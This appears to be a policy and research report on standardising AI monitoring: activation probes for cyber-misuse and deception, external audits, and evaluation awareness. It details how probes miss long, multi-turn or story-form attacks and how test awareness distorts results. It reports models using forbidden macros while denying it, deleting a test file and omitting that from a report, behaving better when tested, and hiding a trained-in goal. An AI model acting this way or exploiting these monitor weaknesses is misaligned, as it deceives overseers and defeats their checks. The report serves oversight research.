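Suppose two companies' monitors each flag 3% of responses. Company A's monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so the share of responses that are actually harmful is t = 0.02/0.79, or 2.5%. Company B's has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so its share is 0.025/0.495, or 5.1%. Company B's model therefore produces harmful responses about twice as often. The calculation works only if each monitor's recall and false-positive rate are the same on the company's real traffic as on the test.

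### Prescribing a result or an instrument

Metrologists use both approaches. A laboratory measures Rockwell C hardness by pressing a diamond cone into steel under a set load. A different point or load would measure something else, so the standard has to prescribe the instrument. Mass doesn't depend on the instrument. The institutes in the 2025 kilogram comparison used different instruments, and the comparison tested how well their results agreed. A shared probe resembles the Rockwell test, and a common test for native probes resembles the kilogram comparison.

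AI companies have already chosen different monitor designs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares its own probe for Reflection AI's model Beam with published designs from other developers.

| Developer | Treatment of each token | How the probe combines tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | linear | running average | one turn |
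| Google DeepMind | small neural network | attention in a sliding window, then the maximum | whole conversation |
| OpenAI | small neural network | attention with decay | one turn |
| Reflection AI | small neural network | recurrent network | one request, action or explanation |

A rule requiring one of these designs would force companies that use another to rebuild their monitors. It would also stop all companies from adopting a better design later, and the Gemini study below shows how much the design can matter.

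### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes native monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests often look like legitimate ones, such as a student's question about how attackers carried out a famous breach or a programmer's request to check code for vulnerabilities. Ordinary coding requests are far more common than either, so false alarms on them matter most.

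All the probes use one layer from the middle of the model and differ mainly in how they combine tokens. Let x₁ to xₙ be the activations of a prompt's n tokens. The simplest design averages their linear scores:

mean: f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. The probe learns two further lists, v and q. The token's score is v·yⱼ, and the weight on that score is e^(q·yⱼ).

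attention: f = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

MultiMax: f = maxⱼ (v·yⱼ)

rolling means: apply the attention formula to every run of ten consecutive tokens, and take the highest result

The full versions have several "heads", each with its own v (and q, where the design uses weights), and add up their scores.

A made-up case shows why length matters. A harmful request has 20 tokens, each with a score of 5 and a weight of e⁸ (about 2,981). Every other token has a score of −1 and a weight of 1, and the threshold is 0. The last column is for harmless text in which one stray token has a score of 3 and all the weights are equal.

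| Design | Harmful request in a 40-token prompt | Same request in 900,000 tokens | Harmless 900,000 tokens, one stray score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 5.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| MultiMax | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Rolling means | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.6 |

The attention probe gives each harmful token almost 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one, but the long prompt has 45,000 times as many harmless tokens, so they dominate the average. MultiMax detects the harmful request at any prompt length, but a single stray token is enough to trigger it. Rolling means require several suspicious tokens close together.

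Kramár and colleagues tested this on prompts they had padded with code from public repositories, often to nearly a million tokens. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because including long ones took 22 times the computing resources. They used separate validation data to set each probe's threshold and to choose the best of 100 training runs with different random starting values.

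No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. To prevent overlap, the researchers excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because each reused a request from the short training data. The sets also contained different kinds of text, with ordinary requests coming from one Google product in the training set and from another in the other two sets. None of the ordinary requests in the validation set were about coding, while all of those in the test set were.

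The table gives error rates on the nine kinds of test data for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the text. "Selected" is the rolling-means probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments.

| Error | Kind of text in training set? | Mean | Attention | Selected | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm: ordinary short request | yes | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
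| False alarm: short security question | yes | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarm: multi-turn security talk | yes | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| False alarm: ordinary long request | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Miss: short attack | yes | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Miss: multi-turn attack | yes | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Miss: long attack | no | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
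| Miss: known jailbreak | no | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Miss: attack rewritten as a story | no | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The three probes perform similarly on short attacks, but the mean and attention probes are nearly useless on long ones. An attention probe that was also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of the long attacks, so the design can detect them if the builder pays for the extra training. The MultiMax probes missed almost no long attacks, but one of them raised false alarms on 7.76% of ordinary long requests, and a version with 20 heads did so on 82.14%.

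The selected probe missed over a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. Only 41 of its 3,175 training prompts were attacks of this kind, which may be part of the reason. It also missed 42.46% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

They also paired the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged only the uncertain cases, fewer than 10% of the total. The pair made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The Gemini findings informed the monitors that Google has since deployed in its products. Anthropic's researchers had tried a similar arrangement. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that linear probes performed as well as a separate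 classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model and worked well as a first stage. OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

### Nine error rates as a template

A performance standard could set a limit for each row of this table. Suppose it allowed 2% false alarms on ordinary requests, short or long, and 10% misses on each kind of attack. The selected probe would meet five of the seven limits and fail on multi-turn attacks and stories. None of the 16 classifiers in the study would meet all seven. A MultiMax variant would come closest, failing only on ordinary long requests, where it raised false alarms on 43.97%.

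Separate limits on missed attacks and false alarms are safer than a single overall score. Kramár and colleagues ranked their classifiers by a weighted average that gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on security questions 2. In an earlier version of the study, missed attacks had a weight of 1, and an attention probe that missed 92.21% of long attacks came third, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that wants to avoid bothering its users could defend either set of weights, but a regulator would probably not want to approve that probe.

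The standard would also have to specify how many cases each row needs. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations all correspond to whole numbers out of 61, so the selected probe's 11.48% was probably seven conversations. Seven out of 61 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 22%.

The choice of texts matters at least as much as their number. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, then left it fixed. On new harmless sessions, it flagged 2.48% of those generated by an automated red-teaming system, 6.93% of those from deployment and 19.30% of those from the security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure has a standard error of more than eight percentage points, but the difference between the other two is much larger than sampling error would explain. An auditor who used 2.48% as p in the formula above,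 when the true figure was 6.93%, could conclude that a model regularly produced harmful responses when it had produced none.

Even the ranking of monitors can depend on the test texts. Alfano and colleagues compared monitors using a version of AUROC limited to false-positive rates up to 10%. On separate pieces of long agent sessions, their probe scored 0.884 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a language model used as a classifier, scored 0.756. On the isolated requests of CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, GLM-5.3 Flash scored higher, at 0.889 to the probe's 0.867. Vendors' error rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same test texts or from texts shown to be equivalent.

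### Which deception the test should cover

Experts can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. They find it harder to agree on deception, which covers bluffing, evasion, white lies, forgery and much else. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether one probe could detect all of these in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers trained each probe on simple factual statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive, and the probe learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They wrote 16 pairs of instructions for different types of deception,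 seven control pairs for harmless behaviour such as joking, and 34 pairs that only reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each setting explained.

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
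| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the experiment's design made a large effect of the instructions likely anyway, because the same statement follows both instructions and only the instruction separates the two classes. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each setting, and they compared only three layers in Gemma. Even so, the lesson for a standard is that whoever writes the instruction pair largely decides what the probe measures.

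The researchers then evaluated the Gemma probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive responses. A probe with the usual general instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small held-out sample, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the general probe. This gain was largest on one part of MASK, a benchmark of lies under pressure, where the general probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. On a dataset in which the prompt openly told the model to lie, the general probe scored 0.984, which left almost no room for improvement.

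The 0.108 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how all of them performed on that dataset. They then generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 types but ranked among the best three for only eight. Knowing the type in advance therefore often helps, but choosing the probe with the matching name is not reliable. The types also overlap. When the researchers grouped the 16 probes by how similarly they scored the same responses, they found only four groups, one of which contained a single probe.

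This means that "deception" is too vague to be a measurand, the quantity a test is meant to measure. A standard would need several narrower ones, each with its own test and limits. MASK offers an example. It first asks a model a question without pressure to establish what the model believes, then asks again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The measurand could then be the share of answers under pressure that contradict the stated belief. Concealing an ability in a safety test would need a separate definition. On data of that kind, the best probe was trained on concealment and reached an AUROC of only 0.657.

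### Tuning to a known test

A vendor that knows the test can improve its score without improving its monitor. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, compared with an average of 0.689 for the general probe. A vendor with a few hundred examples from the official test could probably get an almost perfect score too, and an auditor would learn little about how the monitor handles other lies.

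Developers can tune a monitor to a test without bad intentions. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe's test error and a perfect result. But the gains on the final test were smaller than the validation scores had suggested, partly because the search had favoured designs that happened to do well on the validation data. In a related experiment, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts meant to get past the monitor. The scoring rule counted a missing response as a successful attack, so AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts long enough to crash the server, and the researchers had to change the rule.

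The usual remedy is a hidden test set. Kramár and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they separated validation data from test data, and they found that some of the gains did not carry over to the test data. A regulator could keep its test texts secret and replace some of them every year.

Keeping the test texts secret does not fully protect the test. Someone has to run the texts through the vendor's model, and a vendor that controls the computers can record them. A vendor that is allowed to resubmit can also tune its monitor to a test it has never seen. Kramár and colleagues calculated the effect of picking the best of the 100 training runs by its result on the final test instead of on validation data. In four of ten designs, this would have cut the test error by 45% to 51%, with no change to the design or the training data. A regulator would therefore have to limit the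 number of times a vendor can submit.

Hidden tests also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the labels. Alfano and colleagues examined passages that their probe had flagged but the labels called harmless, and many appeared to be harmful. If a secret test had similar labelling errors, it would penalise the better monitor, and nobody outside the regulator could notice. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, may be a further difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) raises it in its discussion of fixed tests. A deception monitor needs examples of the model deceiving, and a model that recognises the test may not provide any.

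### Monitors that pass for different reasons

Two monitors built in good faith may have the same score and still respond to different things. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of probes with the same architecture on the same sessions. One probe in each pair learned from labels on each request or action, and the other from a single label for the whole session. In one pair, the first probe scored 0.947 and the second 0.958 at recognising harmful sessions, but the first scored 0.900 and the second 0.641 at picking out the harmful requests within a session. A standard that tested only whole sessions would rate the second probe slightly higher, although that probe would be much less useful for stopping a harmful action while it is happening.

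Two deception probes can give different results for the same answer. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The general deception probe flags the answer, but the probe for overt lies does not. The researchers suspect that the general probe reacts to the model departing from its role, while the probe for overt lies comes closer to measuring whether the statement is correct. A test in which every spokesperson lied could not reveal this difference between the probes.

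More varied test cases would catch some of these differences, but only those that somebody has thought of. A standard could include truthful answers from characters who have a reason to lie, and could score separate passages as well as whole sessions. It could also borrow tests from *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) that check whether a probe reacts to surface features. These tests vary the frequency of particular words, shorten harmless queries and change the length of the template around a request.

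Alternatively, the auditor could train the probes. It would write one set of labelled texts, run them through each vendor's model and train a native probe for each model by the same procedure. This would keep a shared probe's single definition of deception without requiring a probe to transfer between models. Outside companies already do similar work. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that the interpretability company Goodfire built for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score on its task. According to Alfano and colleagues, Goodfire has also trained cyber-misuse monitors for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

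Auditor-trained probes require access to activations, and the auditor may have to repeat the work whenever a vendor updates its model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether an unchanged monitor stays reliable after a routine update. Using the same texts also doesn't guarantee that the probes measure the same thing. On Llama 3.3 70B, Natarajan and colleagues repeated only their analysis of variation, so it is unknown whether the instructions that work best for Gemma also work best for Llama.

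A vendor could also meet a performance standard without reading any activations, which a regulator might not intend. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text of each prompt, had a weighted test error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. This hardly matters for cyber misuse, because the harm is usually visible in the text and the probe's main advantage is that it costs less to run. For deception, the reason to look inside a model is that its answers may show no sign of it. A test would have to include such cases to show that a monitor detects them, perhaps using models that researchers have trained to hide a known behaviour.

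## The case for judging models by outputs and records instead

If a classifier that reads only text can pass the same test as a probe, a regulator might decide not to ask for activations and instead judge models by evidence that people can already read: a model's answers, the reasoning it writes out before answering (its chain of thought), transcripts of its work as an agent, and the company's records of incidents. Anyone with access to two companies' models can give both the same prompt and score the answers by the same rules, even if the models' activations differ in length. If a company disputes a finding, the auditor can point to the passage behind it, whereas nobody can check a probe's score of 1.3 that way.

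People who hold this position object to basing a regulatory finding, such as a fine or a refused approval, on a probe's readings before anyone knows how reliable they are. They can still accept that probes are useful inside a company.

### What outside assessors use now

The main example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Over one month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR describes its access in the same terms for all four companies. Each let METR use its most capable internal model and see the model's raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was progressing.

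METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. For motive, it collected incidents from the reports companies publish with new models, from their private disclosures, and from its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the two scales it used to rate each incident. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks, which test how a model tends to behave, usually in invented situations.

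METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The two scales could apply to any company's agents, but counting incidents would not rank the companies fairly, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality.

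METR also judged that people can learn a lot from monitoring written reasoning, at least for now. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do before it produces the next token. For a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. METR used architectural information to confirm that this applies to each company's most capable model. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was a good reflection of what the model went on to do. A new architecture that let models reason more without writing it down would weaken this evidence.

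Reading transcripts can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model sometimes reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would influence its later training. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing standard tests. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. A deception probe might have missed GLM-5.3's reasoning, because the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

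### Redaction and comparison

The companies limited what METR could publish in its report. Any company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR did not publish the comparison a regulator would want, although the four companies' records may well be comparable.

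The terms of METR's reviews have changed since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had set out this approach to transparency in October.

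In that second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An assessor with enough data therefore doesn't need a common monitor to disagree publicly with a company.

More assessors are now getting this kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that assessments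 cover serious incidents and companies' training and oversight practices as well as the models. METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI.

Auditors can learn things from records that they cannot learn from a model's activations, such as whether a company's monitors cover every place where it runs the model. Records also document the period before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. A common probe would have the same limitation if auditors ran it only on the finished model.

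### International guidance on testing outputs

Ten governments and blocs have begun to agree on how to test outputs. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the network's guidance for outside evaluators, covers tests in which a program, often another language model, grades a model's responses.

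Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model so that results are comparable. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits a model badly will not show what that model can do. The network also advises evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. In metrology terms, the first step is stating the measurand and the second is close to calibration.

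However, the guidance deals mainly with capability, or what a model can do. It excludes evaluations of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which largely rules out deception. It also excludes most tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. A regulator could cite it on how to grade answers to chemistry questions, but not on how to measure a model's tendency to lie. The network says it may cover some of the excluded areas later.

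Other methods are also unsettled for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. The case for judging models by their outputs is therefore much stronger for capability than for deception.

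### Models that recognise a test

The main reply to this position is *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AVERI, which works on AI auditing. The paper's argument rests on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

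Evaluation awareness would also distort comparisons between companies. Say two models each misbehave in 6% of cases when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. If the first recognises 10% of the test cases, it will misbehave in 5.4% of them. If the second recognises 60%, it will misbehave in 2.4%. The second model would look more than twice as safe under the same prompts and scoring rules, although the two behave identically in ordinary use.

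Apollo and OpenAI measured how test awareness affects covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts relevant information, by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is strong evidence that test awareness can affect behaviour, since the researchers changed only the reasoning. The experiment required more access than an ordinary customer has, but not access to activations.

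*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that gave Anthropic's models an obvious way to cheat. When a line was added to the prompt explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the result holds, a test that gave usable figures for one version of a model could give misleading ones for the next.

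Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. So an auditor can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed amount to every model's score.

### Models that recognise the auditor

Models also respond to who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known AI figures, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were other celebrities and ordinary Americans. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really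 act that way.

Compared with ordinary users, well-known AI figures lowered that confidence by an average of only 1.4 percentage points, but some individuals had much larger effects. Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, lowered it by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

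The models' written reasoning rarely showed any of this. In the main experiment, a language-model judge found explicit references to the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and references to being tested in 1.5%. But in the tests with Askell's name, Gemini 3.5 Flash referred to the user's identity in 63% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. A regulator that counted such references would conclude that Gemini was much more aware of its users, even though the name shifted behaviour in all six families. So written reasoning, though easy to read, is not automatically comparable across companies.

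The study is also a good argument for testing outputs. Zhong and colleagues found the effect by changing only the name and comparing the answers. An auditor could do the same with its own name and an ordinary one. Any difference between the answers would show roughly how much the auditor's presence had changed the result, whether or not the model mentioned the auditor.

This wouldn't reveal a model that recognised the test under both names. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it has not detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, was less convinced, because random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

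### How reliable are internal readings of test awareness?

Apollo's answer is to look inside the model. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic examined with probes and with an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Apollo gives the rate of unspoken test awareness as 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, has the full breakdown, as shares of the model's turns in simulated conversations:

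| | Model mentions a test | Model does not mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reading shows awareness | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Internal reading does not | 0.8% | 83.0% |

The other 9.4% were ambiguous. The 0.8% covers only turns in which the model mentioned a test and the internal reading showed nothing; expressed awareness totals 1.1%. Even so, reading the text alone would have missed nearly all the awareness that the internal readings picked up.

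But the internal readings also missed most of the awareness that appeared in the text. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the readings detected awareness in only about a quarter of those, or 0.3% of all turns. Timing may explain part of this. In Anthropic's published examples, the reading is taken just before the model starts its response, so it could miss awareness that arose later. If the readings also detected only about a quarter of unspoken awareness, and raised no false alarms, the model would have recognised the test in about 25% of turns.

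The difference matters when interpreting test results. If a model misbehaved in 3% of all turns, but never when it recognised a test, its rate in the remaining turns would be 3.2% if it recognised a test in 7.6% of turns (the three clear categories in the table) and 4.0% if it did so in 25%. The true effect could be larger, because the scenarios most likely to provoke bad behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise as tests.

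The verbaliser's descriptions need checking because its training doesn't directly reward them for being true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other, cut off at the layer being studied, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers reward the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the best pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation. The descriptions usually get the general subject right but sometimes contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions.

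Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check readings of test awareness against the truth, because nobody can observe what a model believes, so they used indirect checks. The verbaliser's readings indicated awareness more often on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These checks are good evidence that the readings respond to something like test awareness, but they don't establish how often a reading is wrong, which a regulator would need to know before relying on one.

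Anthropic also tested whether a model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour, by weakening the internal patterns associated with that awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model became moderately more willing to help people with misuse, but the effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The researchers kept the intervention weak because stronger versions produced abnormal text, so the model may still have recognised many of the tests. The result gives only modest support to the worry that test awareness hides serious deception in this model.

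In Anthropic's two most striking cases, an auditor could find what the model had done by comparing the instructions, the files and the model's report. In one, the task prohibited macros, but the model used them and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. In the other, the model was told not to modify test files, but it then deleted one and left the deletion out of its final report. The verbaliser's readings of the model's activations suggested that it was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, which might explain both acts, but the model never wrote this down. In the second case, another tool, which splits activations into separate features, showed no sign of such thoughts. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the other tool was too limited, but it did not test whether thoughts about a grader had caused either act.

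Outputs are weakest as evidence when a model conceals a goal under questioning. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes a model that its researchers trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. When a second model questioned it, it convincingly denied having such a goal. Someone could have spotted the pattern by comparing its physics answers with its other answers, but only if they had thought to look for it. A goal that the model had not yet acted on would not appear in the record. FAR.AI argues that probes could help in such cases, but says that researchers have done too little to establish whether a probe trained on one kind of data works on another.

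Internal readings are also hard to compare between companies. Each verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so two companies' awareness rates would come from two different instruments. An auditor could still use the readings to decide which tests to repeat. If they suggested that a model had recognised a scenario as a test, the auditor could make the scenario more realistic, run it again and base the finding on what the model then did.

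## What goes wrong when a monitor is moved to a different model

An auditor who wants to use the same probe at every company has to move it between models that differ in architecture as well as training. Some of these differences stop the probe from running. Others are more dangerous because the probe still returns a score, with no sign that the score is wrong.

### Nine differences between models

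The table's last column separates failures that researchers have observed from failures that follow from how the models work but that nobody seems to have tested in isolation.

| Difference | How it can break a monitor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Width (numbers per activation) | The probe has too many or too few weights to compute a score | Certain, by arithmetic |
| Depth (number of layers) | The new model may have no layer with the same number | Certain, by arithmetic |
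| Layer correspondence | The chosen layer exists but represents the property weakly or differently | Tested, with clear losses |
| Tokeniser | The same text becomes a different number of tokens, which changes averages and windows | Expected |
| Chat template | The markers around the user's text change the activation that the probe reads | Tested only for the format of the prompt |
| Attention type | Each token draws on different parts of the text | Tested, with mixed results |
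| Mixture-of-experts routing | Tokens take different paths through the network | One failure, cause unknown |
| Number precision | Rounding shifts every activation slightly | Tested, with little harm |
| Unwritten reasoning | The model may reach a decision at a step that the monitor doesn't read | Expected |

Even a small mismatch of layers can matter. Alpman and Altun moved probes from 60% of the way through one model to the same relative depth in another. They then repeated the experiment at 50%, which is only three layers earlier in a 32-layer model. The median AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.709 for probes that judge whether TruthfulQA statements are true, but barely changed for probes that recognise harmful requests. Part of the loss on TruthfulQA arose because native probes also did worse at the earlier layer. In the 12 pairs of models with both figures, native probes lost 0.065 and transferred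 probes lost 0.157.

Models from different families generally use different tokenisers, so every successful transfer between families is some evidence that a probe can still work after a change of tokeniser. But most of those probes read a single token at the end of the prompt. A change of tokeniser is more likely to affect a monitor that reads windows of text. Google DeepMind's rolling-means design, for example, averages over ten tokens at a time. If another model's tokeniser splits a text into twice as many tokens, ten tokens cover only half as much of it.

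The effect of chat templates is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between two models. The closest evidence comes from Bakker and Louizos, who trained trivia probes on one prompt format and reused them on a shorter one. When predicting the correct answer, native probes on raw activations lost an average of 0.111 AUROC, and native anchored probes lost 0.081. Transferred probes changed by only 0.011. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that the best native probes rely on features specific to one model and one format, which a transferred probe has already lost. If so, a native probe may lose some of its advantage when a vendor rewrites its prompts.

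Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that a direction linked to refusal did not reliably carry over from a model whose tokens can attend to the whole text to one whose tokens can attend only to earlier text. A smaller difference in attention did much less harm among the six models Alpman and Altun tested. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, combines ordinary attention with another mechanism, Gated DeltaNet, yet probes moved to it from other families had a median AUROC of 0.852 on TruthfulQA, the highest for any of the six targets.

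The evidence on mixture-of-experts models comes mostly from GPT-OSS. Bakker and Louizos's transferred mathematics probes failed on this model, but a transferred probe scored 0.976 on its answers to MMLU questions, slightly above the native probe's 0.970, so routing can't be a general obstacle. Alpman and Altun included no mixture-of-experts models, although the design is common among large models.

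Quantisation seems to be a much smaller concern for auditors than fine-tuning. Companies often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits, to make it cheaper to run. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes and then altered the models in 12 ways. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 tests after quantisation, and in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

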